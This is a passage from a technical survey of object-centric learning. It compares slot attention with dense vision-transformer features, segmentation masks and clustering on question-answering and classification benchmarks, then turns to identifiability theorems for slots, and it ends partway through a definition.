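The table shows the percentage of correct answers about unseen combinations with the five-layer transformer, as Kapl and colleagues report it:

| World | Training set | Question only | DINOv2 | DINOv2 slots | SigLIP2 | SigLIP2 slots | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | Easy | 42.0 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 99.2 |
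| CLEVRTex | Medium | 41.8 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 97.5 |
| CLEVRTex | Hard | 41.4 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 58.4 | 59.3 | 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR | Easy | 45.0 | 68.1 | 64.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 93.3 |
| Super-CLEVR | Medium | 44.9 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 66.8 | 62.4 | 91.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | Hard | 43.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 67.0 |
| MOVi-C | Easy | 48.7 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 96.3 |
| MOVi-C | Medium | 47.8 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 57.9 | 84.2 |
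| MOVi-C | Hard | 48.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 55.3 | 78.8 |

### Less information, but easier to use

With the two-layer transformer, slots nearly always outperformed dense features. For DINOv2, using slots instead of dense features changed accuracy on unseen combinations by between -0.3 points on easy Super-CLEVR and +12.3 points on medium CLEVRTex. For SigLIP2, slots raised it in all nine settings, by 1.5 to 9.7 points.

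With five layers, the dense features caught up and scored higher than the slots in every easy setting. Dense DINOv2 scored 85.4% on easy CLEVRTex, compared with 82.5% for its slots. On the hard sets, the DINOv2 slots matched the dense features or beat them by at most 0.4 points. Kapl and colleagues describe the SigLIP2 results as following the same trend, but on hard Super-CLEVR, dense SigLIP2 was still ahead of its slots, with 54.3% against 53.5%. The tables give single values without error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

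The near-ties on the hard sets also reflect how badly both versions did. On hard MOVi-C, dense features and slots both scored 54.0%, 6 points better than guessing from the question. Between easy and hard CLEVRTex, dense DINOv2 lost 30 points and its slots lost 27. Even the transformer that received the true properties dropped to 76.2%, so part of the problem is in the question-answering network, and no image representation could have fixed that part.

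Questions about familiar combinations measure more directly what the slots lose. Three worlds, three training sets and two backbones give 18 comparisons. With a five-layer network, the slots scored lower in 17, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. With a two-layer network, they scored higher in all 18. The slots have evidently lost some useful information, but a small network can make better use of what remains.

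Much of the slots' advantage with two layers also appears on familiar combinations, so it isn't specific to unseen ones. Medium CLEVRTex with five layers is better evidence of a specifically compositional benefit, because the DINOv2 slots were 3.5 points worse than dense features on familiar combinations but 3.0 points better on unseen ones. On Super-CLEVR with five layers, however, accuracy fell slightly more for the slots than for the dense features between familiar and unseen combinations, at all three levels of difficulty.

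### Slots against other ways of compressing

A short list of vectors might be easier to use even if the vectors don't describe objects. To check this, the researchers compressed the dense features in two other ways.

The first was a cross-attention layer with seven learned queries, trained together with the question-answering transformer. It also produces seven vectors, but they don't compete for patches. With a two-layer transformer, the DINOv2 slots scored higher in all nine settings. With five layers, the slots still scored higher on easy CLEVRTex, 82.5% to 78.9%, but cross-attention was better on easy and medium Super-CLEVR, by 0.6 and 0.3 points.

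The second was k-means clustering, which represents the image by the centres of its clusters and needs no training. With seven vectors, it scored 52.7% on easy CLEVRTex with the five-layer transformer, about 30 points below the slots. With 128 vectors, it reached 80.6%. On easy and medium MOVi-C, the 128-vector version beat the slots by about a point. So slots were usually the best choice at seven vectors, but clustering was competitive in some settings with more vectors.

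These controls don't fully remove one weakness in the comparison. Kapl and colleagues trained a new slot model on every dataset variant for 300,000 steps of 128 images each, which is about 960 passes over a set of 40,000 images. The dense features came from a general-purpose encoder that was not adapted to the simulated worlds. Some of the slots' advantage may therefore come from training on similar images rather than from dividing them into objects.

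The cross-attention layer also trained on each dataset, but it learned only from the answers to questions. A closer control would be a compressor without slots that learns to reconstruct the same features from the same images. The researchers did try replacing slot attention with cross-attention inside DINOSAURv2 and got worse results, but they note that the replacement may have needed more tuning.

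The number of slots also affects accuracy. The researchers used seven because a scene has at most six objects and a background, but they also tried other numbers with DINOSAURv2 on CLEVRTex. With the five-layer transformer and the easy training set, accuracy was 71.9% with 5 slots, 82.5% with 7, 83.6% with 9 and 85.7% with 11. The full set of 256 dense vectors scored 85.4%, about the same as 11 slots.

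But there are no extra objects for the extra slots to represent, so they presumably hold parts of objects or of the background. If so, adding them recovers ability but gives up having one slot per object, which was supposed to make slots easy to inspect.

### Savings in compute and training images

The question-answering transformer needs about four times as much computation per training step with dense DINOv2 features as with slots. There are 256 dense feature vectors per image and only 7 slots, but the transformer also has to process the question in both cases, which makes the difference in computation smaller.

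On easy Super-CLEVR, dense DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the slots' compute to reach their best accuracy, and it ended 3.5 points ahead after using three times their compute. The ratio would have been four with equal training steps, but the slot version trained for about 810,000 steps compared with 600,000. On hard Super-CLEVR, the DINOv2 slots matched or beat the dense features at every compute budget. Using more than five layers in the question-answering network didn't reliably help either representation. With 15 layers, dense DINOv2 scored 83.8% on easy CLEVRTex, slightly less than with five.

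These figures cover only the question-answering transformer. The backbone still has to process every image before slot attention can begin, and the slot model also has to be trained. The savings therefore matter most to someone who computes the slots once and then trains many networks on them. Someone who needs only one network might use more compute in total than they would without slots.

Slots also needed fewer training images. Kapl and colleagues varied the number from 1,024 to the full 40,000. On easy MOVi-C, slots beat dense DINOv2 features at every size with the two-layer transformer. With the five-layer transformer, the dense features did better only at 40,000 images. For both representations, the variety of objects mattered more than the number of images. Nearly all the models did at least as well with 16,384 images from the easy set as with all 40,000 from the medium set.

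The researchers also tested whether the results depended on familiar backgrounds. Accuracy hardly changed when they placed the unseen MOVi-C objects in front of new backgrounds. With five layers and training on the easy set, dense DINOv2 scored 60.1% and its slots 59.3%, compared with 60.0% and 59.2% on familiar backgrounds.

### Larger encoders and real photographs

The method comes from an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues, 2024), which also covered photographs. They trained 684 question-answering transformers on 15 kinds of image representation, using about 13 years of GPU time, but did not hold out combinations of properties. Their DINOv2 backbone was a large version with 304 million parameters that returns 256 vectors of 1,024 numbers. For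 photographs they used seven slots of 256 numbers, about 146 times fewer numbers than the backbone returns.

With a two-layer transformer, slots again beat dense DINOv2 features on CLEVRTex and on Multi-dSprites, a dataset of flat coloured shapes. With five or more layers, the dense features almost caught up. The similar pattern with a much larger encoder suggests that the 2026 results don't depend on using small backbones. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that the dense features contain the information about objects, but in a less explicit form that takes a larger network to extract.

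CLEVR, a dataset of plain geometric shapes, was an exception where slots did slightly worse than dense features. The researchers found that DINOSAURv2 was very sensitive to its training settings. Dense DINOv2 already answered 98.9% of the CLEVR questions correctly with 15 layers, which left little room for improvement. A slot attention model without a pretrained backbone reached 92.5%.

For photographs, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used two standard question sets, GQA and VQA-v2. GQA asks about objects and their relations in everyday scenes. On GQA, slots did better than dense DINOv2 features with a two-layer transformer, but the dense features caught up as the transformer grew. The researchers report the same pattern for VQA-v2, but they kept only yes-or-no questions and questions whose answer was a number from 0 to 14. They also reported VQA-v2 results only for the two-layer transformer,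 because larger ones overfitted, so those results can't show whether the dense features would have caught up. They trained each dense model once and each slot model three times.

These results are encouraging because seven slots are too few for many photographs. But GQA and VQA-v2 don't test unseen combinations in the controlled way that the simulated worlds do. Some GQA questions also depend little on the image. Accuracy on questions that compare objects or combine several conditions varied little across representations, probably because much of the answer can be guessed from the wording of the question.

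The same study found that segmentation scores don't reliably indicate how useful slots are. On CLEVRTex, a slot model called STEVE segmented objects badly but had the second-best question-answering accuracy among the slot models. Another model had the second-best segmentation score (ARI) but answered questions poorly. Training a small network to predict an object's properties, such as its shape or size, from a single slot was much more informative. The network's accuracy correlated strongly with question-answering accuracy, and the test took roughly a hundredth of the training time. Improving the masks, for example by merging redundant slots, therefore doesn't necessarily make the slots more useful.

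### Slots as input to language models

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text, usually by turning each image into extra tokens. Many such models use 256 or more tokens per image. *Slot-MLLM* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 slots instead. It can answer questions about images, generate them and edit them.

The first part of the system is a tokenizer called SlotTok, trained on 70 million pairs of images and text. It takes features from two pretrained image encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, and groups them with slot attention. Training combines three goals:

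- A diffusion model has to reconstruct the image from the slots.
- The slots have to match the accompanying text and make it possible to predict that text.
- The regions that the diffusion model associates with each slot have to agree with the regions that slot attention assigned to it.

SlotTok then freezes the slots and learns to approximate each one with four codes from a list of 8,192. An image becomes 128 codes of 13 bits each, or 208 bytes in total. The language model generates images by predicting these codes, the same way it predicts words. To answer questions, it uses the original slots, because the codes lose detail. SlotTok tests two language models, Vicuna with 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, and adapts them with small trainable additions to the weights.

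The table compares the 7-billion-parameter version with other models of about the same size, using scores that Chi and colleagues collected. All the models except the last can also generate images. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there, NaturalBench uses natural images and questions that tend to mislead models, MMBench covers a broad range of skills, and SEEDBench-2-Plus uses images that contain a lot of text.

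| Model | GQA | POPE | NaturalBench | MMBench | SEEDBench-2-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVIT | 47.8 | 83.4 | 52.5 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| SEED-LLaMA | 52.4 | 78.0 | 57.5 | 45.5 | 24.2 |
| VILA-U | 58.3 | 82.7 | 63.1 | 73.6 | 32.4 |
| UniTok | 61.1 | 83.2 | 50.6 | 74.6 | 38.6 |
| Slot-MLLM | 57.3 | 83.0 | 66.1 | 66.8 | 31.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 64.2 | 86.5 | 70.2 | 67.4 | – |

Slot-MLLM beat LaVIT and SEED-LLaMA, the two models most similar to it in design, on nearly every test, even though both used at least three times as much data to train the language model on images. UniTok and VILA-U, which use many more tokens per image, did better than Slot-MLLM on GQA and MMBench but worse on NaturalBench. LLaVA-NeXT, which only answers questions and uses the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as Slot-MLLM, did better than Slot-MLLM on all four tests with a reported score.

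Such comparisons mix the effect of slots with differences in data and training. Slot-MLLM provides a better test by replacing slot attention with ordinary cross-attention in one version of its model. The results suggest that slot attention helps, most of all with where objects are. Without it, the model's GQA score fell from 57.3 to 55.3 and its POPE score from 83.0 to 79.3. On 316 GQA questions about spatial relations, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 66.5%, although with so few questions each figure is uncertain by about 5 points. In image generation, the share of prompts for which the model placed objects in the right position fell from 45.8% to 31.5%.

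### Lost detail and loose grouping

The losses are largest in fine detail. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely a reconstructed image matches the original, with higher values being better. SlotTok's PSNR was 11.2 decibels, or a typical error of about 27% of the full brightness range at each pixel. LaVIT and SEED-LLaMA, which also rely on diffusion models to fill in the picture, had larger errors.

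Slots also preserve small text poorly. Slot-MLLM scored 31.2 on SEEDBench-2-Plus, while Qwen2.5-VL, a specialist model of similar size trained on far more data, scored 70.4. Much of that gap may come from the data, but UniTok's score of 38.6 suggests that having only 32 vectors also limits how well the model can read a page of text. Turning the slots into codes lowered the language model's GQA score further, from 57.3 with the original slots to 54.5 with the codes.

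Pixel accuracy isn't a good goal in itself, though. A version trained with VQGAN, a tokenizer designed for accurate reconstruction, had a better PSNR of 13.8 decibels but a GQA score of only 36.1. The language model needs tokens that relate to words, and reconstructing pixels accurately doesn't provide them.

The slots in Slot-MLLM match objects only loosely. On COCO photographs they had an ARI of 20 out of 100, compared with 14 for the cross-attention version. Going from 32 slots to 64 improved every measure of reconstruction but cut the ARI to 11, because the additional slots split objects into pieces. Chi and colleagues also replaced half of each image's codes at random to test whether each slot held distinct information. This raised the reconstruction's perceptual error by 29.6%, only slightly more than the 27.9% without slot attention. It's therefore hard to attribute the better answers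 to a clean division into one object per token. Slot attention may instead help by keeping each token focused on a smaller region.

### Slots for video

In video, the number of tokens grows with the number of frames, so compression is more valuable. *Persistent Object Narratives for Token-Efficient Video Language Models* (Chen, Meng and Guo, 2026) describes SlotNarrative, which represents an entire video with 144 tokens. It computes 11 slots for each of 100 frames, using features from a frozen SigLIP encoder. A matching procedure without trainable parameters then links slots that seem to show the same object, even if the object disappears for a while and comes back in a different slot. The system keeps up to 16 objects, each with one token for its general appearance and eight for its state in successive parts of the video. The language model, Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters, stays frozen.

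SlotNarrative answered 75.6% of questions correctly on MSVD-QA and 69.8% on MSRVTT-QA, which both use short clips, and 50.3% on ActivityNet-QA, which uses longer videos. Slot-VLM, an earlier slot-based model that used 192 tokens, scored 74.9%, 69.6% and 48.3%. Removing both the linking step and a separate module that tracks motion lowered SlotNarrative's scores to 71.0%, 65.0% and 45.4%.

Compression clearly reduces accuracy on the longer videos. LLaVA-OneVision scored 56.6% on ActivityNet-QA using 6,272 tokens, about 44 times as many as SlotNarrative, which scored 6.3 points lower. Chen and colleagues took the competing models' scores from those models' papers, where the training data differed, and ran their own model only once. They attribute the gap partly to SlotNarrative's weak record of the order of events, since eight summaries per object leave out much of what happens in a long video.

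SlotNarrative uses each slot's attention mask to select the relevant patches, then averages the pretrained encoder's original features over them to represent the object's appearance for the language model. This avoids compressing that appearance into the slot vector, which was trained mainly for reconstruction.

*SlotVTG* (2026), a model that finds the moment in a video matching a description, avoids the permanent loss of tokens in another way. A small adapter in the early layers of the language model groups the visual tokens into slots and then rebuilds the full sequence from them, so later layers still have one vector per original token. An additional training loss encourages tokens to share a slot if DINOv2 gives them similar features. Other models skip slots and get their object regions from segmentation masks. One example in the survey *LMMs Meet Object-Centric Vision* (2026) is PAM,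 which converts features from the segmentation model SAM 2 into tokens for a language model.

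## Objects without a slot module: segmentation masks and grouping already in the features

Segmentation masks can replace slots in image classification as well as in video. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that general segmentation models already separate objects well enough that researchers can cut each object out of the image and encode it alone. Other researchers have found that pretrained backbones already encode which patches belong together. Either finding could make a learned slot module unnecessary.

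### Cutting objects out of the image

Rubinstein and colleagues compared slot models with two segmentation models on the simulated MOVi scenes. SAM was trained on 11 million images and High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) on 151,000, none of them from MOVi.

| Method | MOVi-C, FG-ARI | MOVi-C, mBO | MOVi-E, FG-ARI | MOVi-E, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
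| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

In the crowded MOVi-E scenes, HQES more than doubled the best slot model's mBO. The comparison favours the segmentation models because they were trained on images with masks, while the slot models had to discover objects without any. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that object-centric learning need not stay unsupervised when images with masks exist.

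They then built a probe called Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks (OCCAM), which uses the masks to classify images and requires no training:

1. A mask generator such as HQES divides the image into one mask per object, plus the background.
2. For each mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the image around the object and enlarges the result to full size.
3. A pretrained encoder such as CLIP turns each cutout into a vector, from which a classifier computes class probabilities.
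4. A selection rule picks the cutout most likely to show the main object, and OCCAM returns the classifier's answer for it.

If $a(x, m)$ is the cutout that mask $m$ makes from image $x$, $\psi$ is the encoder, $p$ is the classifier and $m^*$ is the chosen mask, then

$$\mathrm{OCCAM}(x) = p\big(\psi(a(x, m^*))\big).$$

### Misleading backgrounds and the choice of mask

A classifier that has mostly seen polar bears on snow may fail to recognize one on dirt. Cutting out the bear should fix this if OCCAM picks the right cutout. Rubinstein and colleagues tried two selection rules. One needs no label and scores the cutouts by the uncertainty of five CLIP models. The other picks the cutout for which the classifier gives the true label the highest probability. The second rule can't be used in practice because it needs the true label, but it helps separate errors in choosing a cutout from errors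 in making it.

The table shows results with a large CLIP encoder. The Waterbirds figures are accuracies on the worst-performing group of images, and the others are ordinary accuracies on the parts of ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-D that test the effect of misleading backgrounds.

| Masks | Selection rule | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Without label | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
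| HQES | Without label | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | With true label | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES | With true label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

The paper's headline results use the true label, which inflates them because an image with ten cutouts gives the classifier ten chances to get the right answer. Without the label, the gain on ImageNet-D is still very large, but the gain on Waterbirds shrinks to 3.2 points, and on ImageNet-9 the masks make results worse overall. With a SigLIP encoder and HQES masks, OCCAM reached 78.5% on ImageNet-D, compared with 73.3% for the multimodal language model LLaVA 1.5, but OCCAM's figure also appears to depend on the true label.

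A standard test on ordinary ImageNet photographs barely showed this difficulty. The two rules scored 90.1 and 89.6 out of 100 at telling the main object from the background, but they differ by 9.2 points on Waterbirds with HQES masks.

A mistaken choice does less harm if the encoder can still use the rest of the image. AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP, takes the mask as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue and leaves the background visible. With HQES masks and no label, its accuracy on ImageNet-9 rose slightly, from 90.2% to 91.2%. But the background can still mislead it, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D was only 44.7%.

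HQES masks beat FT-DINOSAUR masks in every pairing in the table. However, OCCAM used only FT-DINOSAUR's masks and discarded its slot vectors, so the experiment shows that HQES makes better cutouts but not whether a cutout's vector is better than a slot. *Object-Aware DINO (Oh-A-Dino)* (2025) bears more directly on that question. It tested how well different representations retrieve images containing particular objects, and slots predicted the objects' attributes less well than DINO features did. DINO was unreliable on colour, so the researchers cut out regions using masks derived from DINO's own features, encoded them with a small separate network and appended the result, which improved retrieval.

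Encoding cutouts also takes more computation, since a scene with 20 objects needs 20 passes through the encoder after segmentation. Encoding the image once and averaging the patch features under each mask takes less, and *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) describes objects this way. But by the last layer the encoder has mixed information between patches, so the average under a bear's mask may still contain information about the snow.

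### Clustering the patches

Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) also do without the segmentation model. They represent an image by the centres of k-means clusters of its patches. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. They evaluated the centres on scene classification and on recognizing actions in videos, and they want the field to return to its original goals and rely less on segmentation scores. Kapl and colleagues borrowed the method for the clustering control in their question-answering tests.

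K-means groups patches by resemblance, so it tends to put two zebras in one cluster. *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024) found that DINOv2 features mostly reflect what kind of thing a patch shows. Clustering them on COCO gave an FG-ARI of 27.4 and an mBO of 24.7. Fine-tuning the encoder together with a slot module raised the clustering scores to 34.0 and 28.7, and the new features separated objects of the same category better. So training with slots can help even someone who plans to use only k-means.

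### A probe for whether two patches share an object

K-means can only use the similarity of whole feature vectors, so it might miss grouping that a backbone stores in a less obvious form. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi et al., 2025) uses a probe to look for this grouping. The probe is a small classifier that takes a frozen model's feature vectors $x$ and $y$ for two patches and estimates the probability that the patches belong to the same object.

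A linear probe can't do this well. It scores a pair by $w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b$, adding a separate contribution from each patch. Suppose $w \cdot x$ equals $r$ for every patch of the red ball and $u$ for every patch of the blue ball. Two red patches score $2r + b$, two blue patches score $2u + b$, and a mixed pair scores $r + u + b$, which is the average of the other two scores. So if both same-object pairs score above zero, the mixed pair must too.

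The best probe was quadratic:

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ reduce each patch to a much shorter vector, and the probe takes the dot product of the two. $W_2$ is a copy of $W_1$ with the signs of some rows flipped, which makes the order of the patches irrelevant. If every red patch becomes $(1, 0)$ and every blue patch $(0, 1)$, the dot product is 1 within a ball and 0 between balls, so $b = -0.5$ separates the two cases. An attention head compares patches in a similar way, through the dot product of a query and a key.

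Li and colleagues trained the probe on photographs from ADE20K, which come with a mask for each object. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

| Backbone | Best accuracy (%) | Gain over always answering "different" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 14.1 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 14.9 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 17.6 |
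| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 16.2 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 84.2 | 11.6 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 3.7 |

For DINOv2-Large, the probe made nearly two-thirds fewer errors than the baseline. It also beat a probe that first predicted each patch's category and then compared the categories, so the features contain more than whether two patches share a category. MAE, which learns by filling in masked parts of images, did poorly, which suggests that the signal depends on the training objective. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise found the strongest object structure in models trained with the DINO objective. Models with stronger object structure also predicted people's reaction times in a grouping task more accurately.

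The signal's strength varies across layers. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. Early layers of DINOv2 grouped similar surfaces, middle layers distinguished individual cars, and late layers increasingly merged all the red cars. This is a problem for DINOSAUR, which reads only the final layer.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses the signal by shuffling part of each patch vector among the patches of an image. They shuffled the part that the probe reads in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, then retrained the segmentation heads. The score for segmenting individual objects (mIoU) fell from 35.1 to 28.2, the score for segmenting categories fell from 44.1 to 39.2, and the backbone's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead replaced that part of each vector with its average over the patch's true object,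 the score for individual objects rose to 37.0.

These results are suggestive, but shuffling would also do damage if the same part of the vector held other useful information. Li and colleagues assume a clean split between grouping and other features, and don't claim to have shown that grouping causes better performance on later tasks. Still, they suggest that models may not need explicit modules such as slot attention to fix grouping errors. Better training objectives or small architectural changes might strengthen the grouping that backbones already do.

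### Distance, size and similar neighbours

A probe can reach high accuracy by linking nearby patches, because two patches of one object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's answer changes with the distance $d$ between two patches of the same object. The probability that it calls them the same follows

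$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c,$$

which falls towards a floor $c$ over a typical length $\lambda$. On COCO, with DINOv3 features, it dropped from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart, with $\lambda$ at about 5.5 patches. At that distance, the probe leans towards calling two patches of the same object different. The decline appeared with three kinds of probe and also with CLIP features, but the fitted value of $\lambda$ varied, so the existence of the decline is better established than its exact length.

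The probe did worst on large objects because they contain more pairs of distant patches. On ADE20K, it recognized 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. It was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating neighbouring objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than neighbours of different classes, such as a chair and a table. This gap remained after Singal matched the pairs by distance or object size. Partly hidden objects were no harder once he matched for size. This is a single-author preprint, and Singal doesn't identify the cause of the decline.

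*Objects as Addresses* (2026) shows that, on COCO, ranking pairs of patches by how close together they are separates same-object pairs from pairs on two objects of the same category with an AUC of 0.79. AUC is the probability that a random same-object pair ranks above a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper then removes this distance shortcut by comparing only pairs with the same distance and direction between their patches. Under this control, the similarity of ordinary patch features gives an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight base-size backbones.

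Selected attention heads did better, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.81 on held-out images from VOC. In these heads, patches of one object tend to draw information from the same region of the image, which the paper calls their attention address. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, and $p_j$ is the position of patch $j$, the address is the average position

$$\mu_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j .$$

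A person's head and torso look different but have similar addresses. When the researchers pasted identical zebras into a photograph, each zebra had its own address, which moved when they moved that zebra. Even MAE had attention heads that separated objects well, with an AUC of 0.81. Li and colleagues' weak result for MAE may therefore be due to their probe reading patch features rather than attention.

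The attention heads also give a better way to cluster patches. Part of each query determines where the patch attends, and the researchers reduced this part to five numbers. Grouping patches by those numbers on COCO scenes with repeated objects gave an FG-ARI of 61.5, compared with 28.9 for final-layer DINOv2 features and 35.6 for the slot model SPOT. The method needed no training, only a small set of labelled images for choosing the head and one setting. But the groups were fragmented in the background, which FG-ARI ignores, and object boundaries were imperfect.

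### What masks and probes leave out

A mask shows where an object is, but not how the object moves or what affects it. Perfect masks of the red and blue balls would look the same whether or not a spring connected them. OCCAM's cutouts contain even less, because cropping and enlarging an object removes its position and size. Predicting the balls' motion would require taking their positions and sizes from the masks, following each ball from frame to frame, and training another model to learn the interaction.

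This objection is a reason to doubt that segmentation is enough, but it is a weaker reason to prefer slots, which also need a separate model to learn interactions. Rubinstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they could find little evidence that object-centric methods improve sample efficiency or help identify causal mechanisms. Kapl and colleagues have since provided evidence on sample efficiency, but only in simulated scenes. *Rethinking Object-Centric Representations in the Era of Foundational Segmentation Models*, a related workshop paper on OCCAM, calls for new benchmarks that show where slot methods are the better choice.

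Masks make a model easier to inspect. A person can look at a mask, redraw it, and know that no pixel outside it can affect the answer, because the encoder never receives those pixels. Rubinstein and colleagues used masks to examine CounterAnimals, a dataset of animals in front of common and uncommon backgrounds. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the uncommon ones. When they painted the backgrounds grey, the gap was still 8.5 points, so more than half of the original gap probably comes from something other than the background, such as harder photographs. The vector for each cutout, though, is as hard to interpret as any other output of the encoder.

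Clusters are also easy to display, since each one corresponds to a set of patches. Deleting a cluster has less predictable effects than deleting a cutout, because earlier layers may have mixed information about the object into the features of other patches.

A probe can show which patches a backbone groups together, but it doesn't isolate a representation of one object, such as a red ball, that a person could delete or replace. *Objects as Addresses* comes closest to such an edit. The researchers substituted the five numbers from a patch on a second person into one attention head's query for a patch on the first. That head's attention moved to the second person, and the five numbers predicted 82% of the variation in how far it moved. Later heads still favoured the first person, so the edit controlled one head but not the object's identity throughout the network.

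Researchers can also use the backbone's grouping to improve a slot module instead of replacing it. Video slot models usually run three rounds of slot attention on the first frame and two on each later frame. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) starts the slots from object locations found in DINOv2's features, which produces stable masks sooner and still gives each object its own vector.

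## When slots provably match the objects in a scene

A slot can have a perfect mask and still hold information about other objects. Identifiability theorems give conditions that guarantee blockwise recovery, meaning that each object has its own slot, which holds information about that object only. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved what they believe is the first such result for slots learned without labels.

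### One pixel, one object

Suppose a scene contains $K$ objects, each described by $M$ numbers for its size, colour, position and so on. These numbers form the true slots $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and a generator $f$ turns them into an image $x = f(z)$. The theorem requires the generator to be smooth and have a smooth inverse, so that the image determines every property. Every combination of properties has to be possible, but the theorem doesn't restrict how common each one is, so cups may usually appear with tables.

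Compositionality means that each pixel depends on at most one object. Let $I_k(z)$ be the set of pixels that would change if the properties of object $k$ changed slightly:

$$I_k(z) = \Big\{ n : \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}(z) \neq 0 \Big\}.$$

The generator is compositional if $I_k(z)$ and $I_j(z)$ never overlap for any two different objects $k$ and $j$. The sets can change from scene to scene, since objects move.

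This condition alone would still allow one slot to hold two things that people regard as separate objects. Irreducibility rules that out. It uses the Jacobian $J$, a table of derivatives with one row per pixel and one column per property. The rank of a group of rows is the number of independent quantities needed to produce small changes in those pixels. An object is irreducible if, however one splits its pixels into two groups $S$ and $S'$,

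$$\operatorname{rank}(J_{S \cup S'}) < \operatorname{rank}(J_S) + \operatorname{rank}(J_{S'}).$$

The two halves of a ball share its position and colour, so describing them separately takes more numbers than describing the ball once.

The theorem assumes that the true generator is compositional and that its objects are irreducible. Under these assumptions, each learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one true slot if the model encodes every image without losing information, has slots of the right size, and has a compositional decoder.

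### Two objects and four pixels

Suppose a red ball covers pixels 1 and 2, a blue ball covers pixels 3 and 4, and each ball has a single property, its brightness. Let the image be $x = (z_1,\, 2z_1,\, z_2,\, 3z_2)$. The Jacobian has one block per ball:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both balls are irreducible. Rows 1 and 2 each have rank 1, and together they still have rank 1, which is less than $1 + 1$.

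Now take a model with learned numbers $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ that reproduces every image. By the chain rule, $J = \hat J H$, where $\hat J$ is the Jacobian of the model's decoder and $H$ is an invertible 2 by 2 matrix that relates the true numbers to the learned ones. Multiplying by $H$ does not change the rank of any group of rows. If the decoder is compositional, each row of $\hat J$ has only one entry that isn't zero, which leaves three possibilities:

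1. The model splits the red ball, so pixel 1 depends on $\hat z_1$ and pixel 2 on $\hat z_2$. Those two rows of $\hat J$ would have rank 2, but the same rows of $J$ have rank 1. This is a contradiction, and the same argument applies to the blue ball.
2. The model puts both balls in $\hat z_1$. All four rows of $\hat J$ would then have rank 1, but $J$ has rank 2, so this is also a contradiction.
3. Each ball has its own learned number. This is the only case left.

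If the red ball belongs to $\hat z_1$, the first row of $J = \hat J H$ shows that $\hat z_1$ doesn't change with the blue ball's brightness.

The rotated model from the first section, which stores $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $(z_2 - z_1)/\sqrt 2$, can also reproduce all these images. But each number it stores affects all four pixels, so its decoder is not compositional and the theorem excludes it.

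Irreducibility is also needed. Suppose each ball instead has two properties, the brightness of each of its two pixels. A model could then put pixels 1 and 3 in one slot and pixels 2 and 4 in the other. The model would be invertible and compositional, but each slot would hold half of each ball.

The general proof uses the same kind of counting. The model has $K$ slots of $M$ numbers, which is just enough to describe the scene. Splitting an irreducible object between slots would duplicate the information its parts share, so the description would need more than $KM$ numbers. The argument therefore fails if the slots have more capacity than the scene requires, as they usually do in practice.

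### Scoring the match

Brady and colleagues measure how far a decoder is from compositional with a quantity called the compositional contrast. For each pixel and each pair of slots, it multiplies the sizes of the two slots' effects on the pixel, then adds up the products:

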